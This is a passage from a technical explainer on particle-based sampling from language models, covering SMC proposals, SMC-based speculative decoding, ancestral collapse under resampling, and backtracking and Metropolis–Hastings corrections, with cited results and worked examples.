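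Proposal mismatch still adds computation, though, because the expected running time is proportional to $NH\eta$. The program needs fewer particles but more draws per particle. In the lemma example, $\eta$ is about 1,000, so the program discards about 999 blocks for each one it keeps. Choosing $\eta$ is also difficult, because a single text whose value is badly underestimated can make the largest increase in $\hat V$ enormous.

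The advantage also shrinks as the errors in $\hat V$ grow. Golowich and colleagues prove that if $\hat V$ can be wrong by a factor of up to about 20, no method that selects particles using only the scores so far can succeed at every length with a fixed number of particles. Their lower bound on this number is mainly of theoretical interest, because it is still below two at a million steps.

### An early test on rare outputs

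In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the proposal matters when successful outputs are rare. They used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". They aimed to sample from the model's distribution over stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such story by sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

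Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal usually found no qualifying story. Resampling with a learned value estimate produced nearly exact samples, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and adding resampling to it made no noticeable difference because the proposal already used the information in the value estimate. These comparisons don't include the compute used to train the value estimate.

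To judge how close the samples were to the target, Zhao and colleagues used two bounds on $\log Z$. SMC's estimate $\hat Z$ is correct on average, and the logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log \hat Z$ is at most $\log Z$. The upper bound requires one exact sample from the target. The program runs SMC with that sample as one of the particles and guarantees it at least one copy at each resampling step. The average of $\log \hat Z$ over such runs is at least $\log Z$:

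$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary runs}}[\log \hat Z] \;\le\; \log Z \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs with an exact sample}}[\log \hat Z].$$

They prove that the gap between the two averages is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between SMC's output distribution and the target, so a small gap guarantees that the output distribution is close to the target.

This test can detect failures that the effective sample size (ESS) misses. In the earlier example, a program draws 1,000 times from a million equally likely outputs, misses the one that holds half the target's probability, and still reports a perfect ESS. If the other outputs have reward factor 1, $\log Z$ is about 0.69. The lower bound is about 0.01 and the upper bound about 3.46, a gap wide enough to reveal the problem. The upper bound is high because half of the exact samples are the missing output, which has an enormous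 weight.

However, exact samples are often unavailable for the problems where SMC is most needed. For the toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues could get them by slow rejection sampling. They also tested an infilling task, in which the program must write 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token ending. For this task, they had the base model write 25 tokens and used the last ten as the given ending, which makes the first 15 an exact sample for that ending.

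Infilling was much harder for the learned proposals. On a version of the toxicity task that weighted stories by the classifier's probability, the target's KL divergence from the best twist-induced proposal was 1.07 nats. By the $e^{\text{KL}}$ rule for importance sampling, that is about three draws. For infilling, the divergence from the best such proposal averaged 7.43 nats, or about 1,700 draws. How much a learned proposal helps therefore depends heavily on how well the value network can learn the task.

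### Proposals that need no learned value function

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use information already available to get better proposals. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* separates constraints by how quickly they can be checked. A grammar check can test tens of thousands of possible next tokens in parallel, so the method includes it in the proposal. Running a partial Python program on a test case is too slow for that, so the method does it once for each extended particle and uses the result in the weight. For database queries, the proposal uses the grammar to ensure valid syntax, and the weight depends on whether each column belongs to the table being queried.

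As in SMC steering, the weight also corrects the bias caused by blocking tokens one at a time. On one representative problem from each of four domains, leaving out this correction moved the output distribution significantly further from the target. The correction improved or preserved task accuracy. For Python, each step was a whole line of code, so that resampling compared programs at similar points.

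Power-SMC, whose target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha$, draws tokens at temperature $1/\alpha$. Azizi and colleagues prove that this is the only proposal that removes the variance from the choice of token without looking ahead. This follows from the derivation above, because the best proposal for this target is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^\alpha$ rescaled to sum to one. Drawing from it takes no more compute than ordinary sampling.

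The remaining weight is $\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)^\alpha$, which is larger when the model's next-token distribution is more concentrated. With $\alpha = 4$, it is 0.125 for two equally likely tokens and 0.656 for two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If one particle goes through ten steps of the first kind and another goes through ten of the second, their weights differ by a factor of about 16 million. Even the best one-step proposal can therefore leave very uneven weights over a long text.

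An instruction in the prompt can also improve the proposal. For example, a program could add "avoid the letter c" to the prompt, draw tokens from the base model, and weight each token by its probability without the instruction divided by its probability with it. The target stays the same, so the weights correct any unwanted effect of the instruction on style or content.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the target combines several prompts or models. In one test with GPT-2, they multiplied the probabilities of completions under "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to favour people who are both. The simplest proposal multiplies the next-token probabilities and rescales at each step, but it gave too much probability to generic completions such as "a great guy." The products of whole-string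 probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the probabilities under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author, while the step-by-step probabilities had a correlation of only 0.09. This target doesn't involve a reward, but the test shows how misleading a reasonable-looking proposal can be without weights.

A smaller language model can serve as a proposal for a larger one, and it takes less compute to run. In standard speculative decoding, a small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The program discards everything after the first rejected token, which guarantees exact samples from the large model but makes the speed vary. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps all the drafted tokens and weights each particle by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This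 makes the speed predictable but the samples approximate.

With a 1-billion-parameter draft model and a 70-billion-parameter target model, this method was 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation and 2.36 times as fast as optimised speculative decoding. Its accuracy stayed within 3% of the target model's. Extra particles add little time at first, because a graphics processor spends most of its time during generation loading the model's weights, which leaves some of its computing power unused.

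The error after one round of drafting is at most of order $\sqrt{(1+D_{\chi^2})/N}$, where $N$ is the number of particles and $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-square divergence of the large model from the draft model over the whole block. If the squared probability ratio averages 1.1 per token, $1+D_{\chi^2}$ is about 1.5 for a 4-token draft and 4.6 for a 16-token draft, so the longer draft needs about three times as many particles for the same error bound. Emara and colleagues do not establish how the error accumulates over many rounds.

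The best draft model also depended on the method. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary speculative decoding worked best with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model, while the SMC version worked best with a 3-billion-parameter one. A poor draft model only slows down ordinary speculative decoding, which is exact, but it makes the SMC version less accurate. Adding a reward only requires an extra factor in the weights, so the same approach could speed up reward-guided decoding. A fine-tuned model can serve as the proposal in the same way.

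### What no proposal can reach

All these corrections require the proposal to give positive probability to every output that the target can produce. If it doesn't, the program never draws the missing outputs, and adding particles won't recover them. Small omissions add up over a long text. Suppose a program considers only the most likely tokens, and this excludes 0.1% of the target's probability at each step. At $H = 1{,}000$, the outputs it can't produce make up about 63% of the target's probability. This loss can't be detected from the weights, because only outputs that the program has drawn have weights.

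A program can fix this by widening the proposal, but that doesn't help if the base model assigns zero probability. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0$, the importance weight of $y$ is zero even if another model proposes it and it earns the highest possible reward. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so exact zeros mostly come from cut-offs or rounding and are much less common than extremely small probabilities.

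With an exponential tilt, outputs that the base model almost never produces usually remain too rare to sample in practice. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the tilt can multiply an output's probability by at most about 22,000. A correct answer with base probability $10^{-12}$ would then appear at most once in about 45 million samples, even with a perfect sampler.

A yes/no reward has no such cap. If that answer is the only one that passes, the target produces it every time. Sampling from the base model and reweighting would still take about $10^{12}$ attempts on average to find it. A better proposal could find it much sooner, but only with guidance towards the answer. A million base-model completions would almost certainly include no successes from which to train a value estimate, so the guidance would have to come from another source, such as a known rule, a more capable model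 or training on related problems.

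## Why do particle populations collapse in practice?

Even with a good proposal, a population of particles can lose its variety during generation. By the end, 32 candidate solutions may differ only in their endings. Two separate failures can waste particles this way, and the standard remedy for one causes the other.

### Weight degeneracy and ancestral collapse

Weight degeneracy occurs when one or a few particles carry almost all the weight, which makes the effective sample size (ESS) low. Resampling corrects this by making the weights equal again.

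Ancestral collapse is the loss of diversity in early text when all surviving particles descend from one earlier particle. Resampling causes it because each copy starts with its parent's text and differs only in the text generated afterwards.

The ESS does not show this loss. Multinomial resampling, the scheme used so far, draws particles independently, so if all the weights are equal, a given particle gets no copies with probability $(1-1/N)^N$. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that resampling 16 equally weighted particles once leaves copies of only 10.3 of them on average. The ESS is 16 both before and after.

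*Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off in which resampling less often preserves more ancestors but lets the weights degenerate.

### How soon all particles share one ancestor

Suppose the program resamples after every step and the weights are always equal. Two particles then have the same parent with probability $1/N$, so tracing them back to a common ancestor takes $N$ steps on average. When $k$ distinct ancestors remain, there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that could merge, so the next merger takes about $2N/(k(k-1))$ steps. Adding up these waits gives

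$$\sum_{k=2}^{N} \frac{2N}{k(k-1)} = 2N\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) = 2(N-1).$$

For 32 particles this is 62 steps, 32 of which are spent waiting for the last two ancestral lines to merge. The time varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about $1.08N$, or 34 steps for 32 particles. Koskela and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ancestry of SMC particles approaches this merging process as $N$ grows. Geneticists call it the Kingman coalescent and use it to model family trees.

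Unequal weights make particle lineages merge faster. Under multinomial resampling, two particles share a parent with probability equal to the sum of the squared normalised weights, which is $1/\text{ESS}$. The number of resampling steps back to a common ancestor of all particles is therefore roughly twice the typical ESS just before resampling. A low ESS before resampling indicates that ancestors are being lost rapidly, but the ESS afterwards does not show how many have already been lost.

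The table applies this estimate to a solution of 300 steps, with resampling after every step.

| Particles | ESS before each resampling | Average steps back to a common ancestor | Opening steps that all candidates share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 286 |
| 32 | 8 | 16 | 284 |
| 32 | 16 | 31 | 269 |
| 32 | 32 | 62 | 238 |
| 128 | 128 | 254 | about 80 |

With 32 particles, all candidates therefore share about 79% of the solution even in the best case, and 95% if the ESS stays at 8. In the last row, the average shared part is longer than 300 − 254 = 46 steps because the number of steps back to the common ancestor varies widely between runs. Some runs share a long opening, and those that would need more than 300 steps to reach a common ancestor share nothing.

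These figures are only a guide for language models. The theorem of Koskela and colleagues assumes that weights stay within fixed bounds and that the current state has only a limited effect on the probability of each next state. Text violates the second assumption because each state is all the text so far, and the next state must begin with that text. But in a simulation that broke both assumptions, the time still grew in proportion to $N$, including when three other resampling schemes were used.

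Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, need only the bound on the weights. If every incremental weight lies between $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, each particle has a chance of at least $\varepsilon/N$ in every resampling draw. One can therefore treat each draw as a uniform choice with probability $\varepsilon$ and a weighted choice otherwise. Counting only the mergers among uniform choices gives a slower process that is easier to analyse, and its average time back to a common ancestor is at most

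$$\left(1 + \frac{8}{\varepsilon}\right) N \log N.$$

For 32 equally weighted particles, the bound is about 1,000 steps, or 16 times the estimate above. It also rises as the weights become more uneven, a behaviour that Jacob and colleagues consider unrealistic. But the bound does not depend on the length of the output. However long the text, the candidates share a single trunk and differ only in a final stretch of limited average length, which Jacob and colleagues call the crown of the family tree.

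### When a shared opening does harm

Ancestral collapse doesn't necessarily distort a single output. If the weights are equal at every step, any one final particle is still an exact sample from the base model, however many ancestors the population has lost. The loss matters when a program needs several different answers, or when evidence about an early choice arrives late.

For example, suppose a solution can open with either of two approaches, which the base model chooses equally often. Only one can succeed, but the scores do not differ between them until step 300. If 32 particles are resampled after every step, both approaches survive to the end in only about one run in 9,000. In about half of all runs, every particle uses the wrong approach, so selecting by final score cannot find a correct solution. Without resampling, all 32 would use the wrong approach in about one run in 4 billion.

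Statisticians see the same problem when they use particle filters to estimate a system's whole history. According to *Efficient particle-based online smoothing in general hidden Markov models* (2014), such estimates rest on practically "a single draw" when the record is long. Jacob and colleagues note that estimates of the current state can remain accurate, because they depend less on the distant past. But the reward for a finished proof also depends on its early lines, since one mistake in the first line can invalidate the whole proof.

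### Reward models that commit too early

Adaptive resampling would avoid the loss in the two-approach example, because equal weights never trigger resampling. It helps less when the scores differ sharply from the start without good reason. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that PRMs often produce such scores.

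Researchers sampled completions of 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark to estimate how often each partial solution would end in a correct answer. The scores from a 7-billion-parameter PRM were consistently higher than these success rates. A weaker PRM overrated partial solutions even more.

Overrating does harm through differences between scores. If it raised every weight by the same factor, the factor would cancel. Ahmadi and colleagues, for instance, use the odds $r/(1-r)$ as the weight in their experiments with a PRM, where $r$ is the average step score. A solution with a score of 0.95 has eight times the weight of one with 0.70, whereas scores of 0.55 and 0.45 differ in weight by a factor of 1.5. High scores can therefore make the weights very uneven before there is much evidence to justify it.

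On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, Giannone and colleagues found that the variance of the weights rose rapidly early in generation. On AIME 2025, accuracy was higher when the ESS was higher. This correlation doesn't prove that a low ESS caused the errors, partly because the runs compared used different numbers of particles.

Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, flattens the weights during the first half of generation whenever the ESS is at or below $N/2$. At step $h$ of $H$, it divides the log weights by a temperature

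$$\frac{N}{\text{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{h}{H}\right).$$

If the ESS is $N/4$ at the start, the temperature is 4, which reduces a 100-to-1 weight ratio between two particles to about 3 to 1. If the ESS is the same halfway through, the temperature is 2, and the ratio falls only to 10 to 1.

An optional look-ahead also samples one further step for each particle, scores it with the PRM, and multiplies the particle's weight by that score. The program then resamples the particles and discards the extra text. A particle's chance of survival therefore depends partly on how well a sampled next step scores.

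Flattening alone raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH500 from 60.15% to 66.42%. The test used 128 problems, so the number of correct answers rose from 77 to 85, and each percentage has a standard error of about four points. Averages over three runs were almost the same, at 60.28% and 66.31%, but repeating runs reduces only the randomness from decoding, not from the choice of problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, flattening added one correct answer.

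On AIME, Giannone and colleagues averaged accuracy over five runs and five population sizes, from 2 to 32 particles.

| Model and problems | Standard particle filter | With flattening | With flattening and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.4% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2025 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 18.6% | 20.8% | 23.0% |

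Giannone and colleagues write that flattening helps most with few particles, but their results do not consistently support this. With two or four particles on AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of problems with flattening and 6% without it. With 16 particles, it solved 20% with flattening and 10% without it. They also acknowledge that flattening cannot compensate for a reward model that is consistently wrong.

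### Lost lineages in diffusion language models

Ahmadi and colleagues published the most direct measurements of ancestral collapse in October 2026. They studied diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in many positions at a time, not strictly left to right. Their programs generated 256 tokens in eight blocks of 32, with 16 particles, and could resample only between blocks.

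The baseline, self-rewarding SMC, uses no external reward. It multiplies a particle's weight by the model's probability for each token added to that particle. These weights quickly become uneven. If one particle's tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and another's each have 0.8, the first particle's weight is 43 times as large after one block.

A lineage is the set of particles descended from one initial particle. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, an average of 5.2 of the 16 lineages survived with LLaDA-1.5, and only 1.1 with Dream-7B. With equal weights, it would take about 30 resamplings for all the particles to descend from a single ancestor, but these programs could resample at most eight times.

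To preserve more lineages, Ahmadi and colleagues use an earlier resampling scheme called Chopthin, which leaves the weights partly unequal. It treats particles differently according to a weight threshold:

- A particle below the threshold survives with probability equal to its weight divided by the threshold. If it survives, its weight rises to the threshold.
- A particle of moderate weight continues unchanged.
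- A heavy particle splits into copies that share its weight.

With their settings, Chopthin keeps the largest weight after resampling to at most 5.8 times the smallest, which guarantees an ESS of at least $N/2$. Chopthin doesn't change the target, because each particle's expected total weight stays the same. Before resampling, they also raise every weight to at least $1/N$ of the largest, which gives very light particles a better chance of surviving.

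Experiments with LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K tested each part separately. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 final answers is correct.

| Resampling scheme | Lineages, no floor | Lineages, with floor | Coverage, no floor | Coverage, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.21 | 6.25 | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.21 | 7.62 | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.52 | 10.04 | 92.9% | 94.2% |

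The full method raised coverage by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points in all 12 settings tested, which spanned two models, four benchmarks and two kinds of guidance. When a separate reward model chose the final answer, accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 settings, but this evidence is weaker because the 95% confidence interval includes zero in six of them. The largest accuracy gain was on the HumanEval programming benchmark, where Dream-7B improved from 48.8% to 67.1%.

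Preserving lineages is useful only if the program can identify the correct ones. On GSM8K with Dream-7B, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.7% when the reward model selected the answer, but fell from 77.7% to 72.9% with majority voting. It also fell, from 77.6% to 70.6%, when answers were selected by the model's own confidence, as one might expect, since the method deliberately keeps lower-confidence answers.

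Ahmadi and colleagues also review other particle decoders from 2026. For diffusion models, S³ scores candidates with a composite verifier, POKE-SMC scores them by looking ahead, and TRI-TSMC learns a value function. PG-DLM instead revises complete texts. These methods change the guidance or the overall search procedure, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues hold the guidance fixed and change how they resample the population.

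### What one run can provide

SMC raises reward partly by giving up diversity, since each copy of a promising particle replaces a different candidate. In the worst case, a run with many particles yields only one useful answer. For Dream-7B on GSM8K, the baseline's 16 particles produced an average of 1.23 distinct texts. Four ways of choosing among them gave accuracies between 77.6% and 78.2%, and picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given only 78.5%.

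This also makes agreement between candidates misleading. When 16 particles inherit the same answer from one ancestor, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the answer is right, unlike agreement between 16 people who solved the problem independently.

A user who wants several independent answers can run SMC several times. Four runs of eight particles take about as much computation as one run of 32 and give four independent outputs, but each smaller run approximates the target less accurately. Best-of-N avoids shared ancestry by generating every candidate separately, but it uses computation to finish poor ones.

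### Comparing the remedies

A program can monitor ancestral collapse with little computation by labelling each initial particle and counting the labels that survive. The full family tree is also easy to store. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) notes that a tree without dead branches and single-child links has at most $2N$ nodes, and that updating it takes time proportional to $N$.

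The simplest remedy is to resample less often. An ESS threshold achieves this when scores are similar, but very uneven weights still trigger resampling. Longer blocks limit the number of resamplings directly. Dividing 300 steps into blocks of ten reduces it from 299 to 29. With 32 equally weighted particles, two or three different openings then survive on average. But a particle that goes wrong early in a block continues to its end.

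Systematic resampling reduces unnecessary losses. It lays the particles' weights end to end on a line, places $N$ evenly spaced pointers along it from a random start, and copies the particle under each pointer. A particle whose expected number of copies is 1.5 therefore gets either one or two. With equal weights, every particle survives, so the collapse described above does not happen.

*Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (Brown, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for given weights, lineages merge more slowly under systematic resampling and similar schemes than under multinomial resampling. Suppose 16 of 32 particles have an expected 1.5 copies each and the other 16 have 0.5. The estimated time back to a common ancestor is about 50 steps with multinomial resampling and 120 with systematic resampling. The gain is smaller when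 a few particles hold most of the weight, because the lightest particles still usually disappear.

Flattening the weights, also called tempering, can protect those light particles. A program can resample in proportion to any positive numbers $a_i$, including flattened weights, without changing the target, provided each copy of particle $i$ keeps a weight proportional to $w_i/a_i$. For example, if two particles have weights 100 and 1, the program can resample them in the ratio 10 to 1 and give their copies weights of 10 and 1. The formulas of Giannone and colleagues don't carry this remaining weight forward, so their flattening changes the distribution the program samples from.

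| Remedy | Effect on the target | Cost in computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling only at low ESS | None | Light particles continue for longer | Uneven scores still trigger resampling |
| Resampling between longer blocks | None | Poor particles continue to the end of the block | Weights can become very uneven within a block |
| Systematic resampling | None | Negligible | Very light particles still disappear |
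| Tempering | Changes it unless copies carry the remaining weight | 37% more time in one test | Weakens good scores as well as bad ones |
| One-step look-ahead | Changes it unless later weights correct for the extra score | A further 12% in the same test | The next step may reveal little |
| Partial resampling (Chopthin) | None | No extra model evaluations | Very light particles still disappear |
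| Weight floor | Changes it by a limited amount | No extra model evaluations | Also keeps particles that deserve a low weight |

The times for tempering and look-ahead come from tests by Giannone and colleagues with 32 particles on AIME 2024. Look-ahead added little time because the program used it in only about 10–12% of steps. In principle, the weight floor of Ahmadi and colleagues could move up to 48% of the total weight in a population of 16. With LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, however, the particles at the floor held only 5.7% of the weight on average.

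None of these remedies can recover an opening that the population has lost. Recovering one requires generating new text from an earlier point, for instance with Markov chain moves, which revise existing particles.

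## Can revising earlier text avoid these limits?

SMC never edits earlier text. A particle with a mistake at step 10 either disappears in a later resampling or keeps the mistake to the end. Other methods can delete recent steps, regenerate part of a text or replace a whole output. Most of them are forms of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly makes random changes to a text, following rules that ensure the text's distribution approaches the target.

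### A random walk that can delete

Rohatgi and colleagues call their method VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It treats generation as a walk on a tree. The root is the empty output, every other node is a partial or complete output, and the children of a text are its one-step extensions. Ordinary guidance only moves down the tree, while VGB can also move up. From the current text $y_{1:h}$, each move works as follows:

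1. With probability 1/2, stay put. Without these pauses the walk would alternate between even and odd lengths and never settle down.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next step $v$ the score $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h}, v)$, and give deletion of the last step the score $\hat V(y_{1:h})$.
3. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its score.

The empty output has no step to delete, and the only move from a complete output is to delete its last step. For complete outputs, $\hat V$ equals the true reward factor $\tau$.

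The extension scores add up to $A(y_{1:h})$, the base model's average of $\hat V$ at the next step. The odds of extending rather than deleting are therefore $A/\hat V$, the weight that one-sequence guidance discards. Guidance had no effect in the earlier example, where scores arrive one step late. When VGB moves, it deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41%, so it uses the late information.

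### Why wrong estimates do not bias the complete outputs

A distribution is stationary if a move leaves it unchanged. This is guaranteed by detailed balance, which requires that for any two neighbouring texts, the probability of being at the first and moving to the second equals the probability of the reverse. Let $S(y_{1:h})$ be the sum of all the scores at a text, and consider the distribution

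$$\tilde\pi(y_{1:h}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})\,S(y_{1:h}).$$

The program chooses each move with probability equal to half its score divided by $S$, so $S$ cancels. Up to the same constant, the two flows between a text and its extension are

$$\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h-1})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})}_{\text{extending}} \;=\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h})}_{\text{deleting}}.$$

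The relative probabilities of complete outputs under $\tilde\pi$ match the target for any $\hat V$. A complete output $y$ is scored only by $\tau(y)$, so $\tilde\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)$, as the target requires. Errors in $\hat V$ change how much time the walk spends at each unfinished text, but they don't affect these relative probabilities.

For example, suppose the acceptable strings are the two-letter strings without a c, and the estimate wrongly rates b at half the value of a. When the program moves, it deletes the letter with probability 3/5 from a and 3/7 from b. The higher deletion rate from a compensates for choosing a too often, so the four acceptable strings all have the same stationary probability, 1/17.

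If $\hat V$ is exact, extending and deleting are equally likely at every unfinished text except the empty one. The length then follows a symmetric random walk, which takes an average of $H^2$ moves to first reach $H$, not counting pauses. At $H = 100$ that is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 steps for ordinary guidance. In the long run, the walk spends $1/(2H)$ of its time at complete outputs.

### What Rohatgi and colleagues prove

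Suppose the final reward is exact and $\hat V$ is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ for every partial output. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a run of about

$$H^2 (1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

moves, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. If the run ends at a complete output, that output's distribution is within $\delta$ of the target in TV. This happens with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, so the program may need about $H$ runs, or $H^3$ moves in total. Longer pauses at complete outputs would reduce the total to about $H^2$, which they suspect is the limit for algorithms of this kind. Unlike one-sequence guidance, VGB does not need $\varepsilon$ to shrink as outputs get longer.

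The proof follows one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Their random walk used approximate counts of a problem's solutions to sample solutions almost uniformly, and VGB extends the walk to any base model and reward.

A trained estimate may be badly wrong on a few texts. A second theorem allows for this by requiring only that $\hat V/V^*$ and $V^*/\hat V$ each average at most $1+\varepsilon$ under the target. It also does not require an exact final reward. The number of moves rises to about $H^5$, and the theorem guarantees only coverage. Except for a share $\delta$ of the target's probability, every output is sampled with at least $\delta/(48H(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ times its target probability. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that factor is about 1/58,000. This can be enough to find a correct answer by drawing many outputs and checking them, but it does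 not make the samples representative.

Golowich and colleagues show that under the same two averages, ordinary SMC gets within $\delta$ of the target in total variation distance with about $H^2/\delta^2$ particles, provided step-level coverage is bounded. This guarantee is stronger but requires the exact final reward.

### VGB on brackets and Python tests

In the experiments, VGB stops at the first complete output, which saves time but reintroduces some bias. In the two-letter example, the first complete output starts with "a" 58% of the time, compared with 67% for ordinary guidance and 50% for the target. On longer c-free strings with trained estimates, VGB was still closer to the target than guidance, and its advantage grew with length. The number of moves grew roughly as $H^2$ when the estimates were trained on plenty of data, and faster when they were trained on less.

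A harder test used the Dyck grammar, the set of strings with correctly matched brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of 32 round and square brackets, 80% of them square. They then had it complete a prefix of 16 round brackets, unlike most of its training data. Each method produced 3,000 completions without access to the true final reward.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
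|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| One guided sequence | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Blockwise best-of-N, 8 candidates per token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Blockwise best-of-N, 32 candidates per 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB combined high accuracy with variety, whereas the most accurate blockwise method kept producing the same few answers. Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, and it cut the number of steps by a factor of five. But if a program can check finished strings, restarting one guided sequence until it passes the check would take only about 29 steps on average.

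The next test did use the true final reward, and measured how well each method matched the target's distribution of opening-bracket positions. VGB had a lower error than one guided sequence on all 12 prefixes tested, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. VGB with momentum was no better than one guided sequence. At this length, VGB took an average of 416 steps per correct completion, about a third fewer than rejection sampling from the base model, which took 604 but is exact.

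In the Python task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote a test case for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for one guided sequence, a difference of about two standard errors. VGB produced a slightly higher share of distinct test cases (37.4% versus 37.0%), and guidance matched the distribution of object types slightly better, but both differences were within the noise.

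VGB was also more accurate on this task when the value network received an average of the language model's internal states over the generated tokens. The advantage disappeared when the network received only the latest token's state, which may contain too little information about earlier mistakes.

Backtracking can also help without a trained value estimate. In another task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter e, which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. The value estimate was $\alpha^{H-h}$ for text without an e and 0 otherwise. With this estimate, VGB is more likely to delete a token than add one when the base model gives next tokens without an e a total probability below $\alpha$. For values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from token blocking, and a larger language model gave VGB's sentences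 higher probabilities.

### Accepting or rejecting whole outputs

Zhu and Lu correct one-sequence guidance without deleting individual steps. Their program keeps one complete output $y$, generates another one, $y'$, by guidance, and then decides whether to switch. This is a Metropolis–Hastings correction, a standard MCMC rule for accepting or rejecting proposed changes. Let $W$ be the product of the incremental weights of an output. The program switches with probability

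$$\min\left(1, \frac{W(y')}{W(y)}\right),$$

and otherwise keeps $y$ for another pass. This rule satisfies detailed balance for the target because $W$ is proportional to the ratio of target to guided probability.

In the two-letter example, strings starting with b have twice the weight of those starting with a. The program therefore always accepts a proposed switch from a to b, but accepts one from b to a only half the time. The chance that the output starts with a is 0.667 after the first pass, then 0.556, 0.519 and 0.506 after the next three. The error, measured from the correct value of 0.5, falls by a factor of three with each pass.

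More generally, let $\rho_{\max}$ be the largest ratio of target to guided probability. Whatever the current output, the next one is $y'$ with probability at least $\pi^*(y')/\rho_{\max}$. Each pass therefore multiplies the bound on the TV error by $1 - 1/\rho_{\max}$. If the Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon$, then $\rho_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)^{2H}$. At $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 32 passes guarantee an error below 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, guaranteeing the same error takes about 80,000 passes, although typical cases may need far fewer.

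When each step is a block of text, the program cannot compute the average $A$ exactly. Zhu and Lu draw a pool of continuations at each step, choose one in proportion to its estimated value, and use the pool's average in place of $A$. The acceptance rule stays exact because the whole pool counts as part of the proposal. Fast convergence requires averages accurate to about one part in $H$, which takes about $H^2$ draws per step, or about $H^3$ per pass. If the program can score every possible next token, it needs no pools, and a pass takes only $H$ steps.

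### Rejecting whole runs of SMC

The method of Golowich and colleagues that accepts or restarts whole SMC runs according to $\hat Z$ is a similar correction. If $\hat V$ is always within a factor of $C$ of $V^*$, the acceptance probability is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\hat Z}{2C\,\hat V(\varnothing)}\right).$$

The cap at 1 is the only source of error, and it takes effect only when $\hat Z$ is more than twice the true $Z$. This is rare with enough particles, and the number required is proportional to $H$, up to logarithmic factors. For $C = 2$, the program needs at most about eight runs on average.

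### Revising a population

Particle Gibbs combines SMC with MCMC. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies it to diffusion language models. The method records the full sequence of partly filled texts that led to one output. It then runs SMC again with this reference sequence as one of the particles and keeps it through every resampling. At the end, it picks one particle's sequence at random as the reference for the next iteration.

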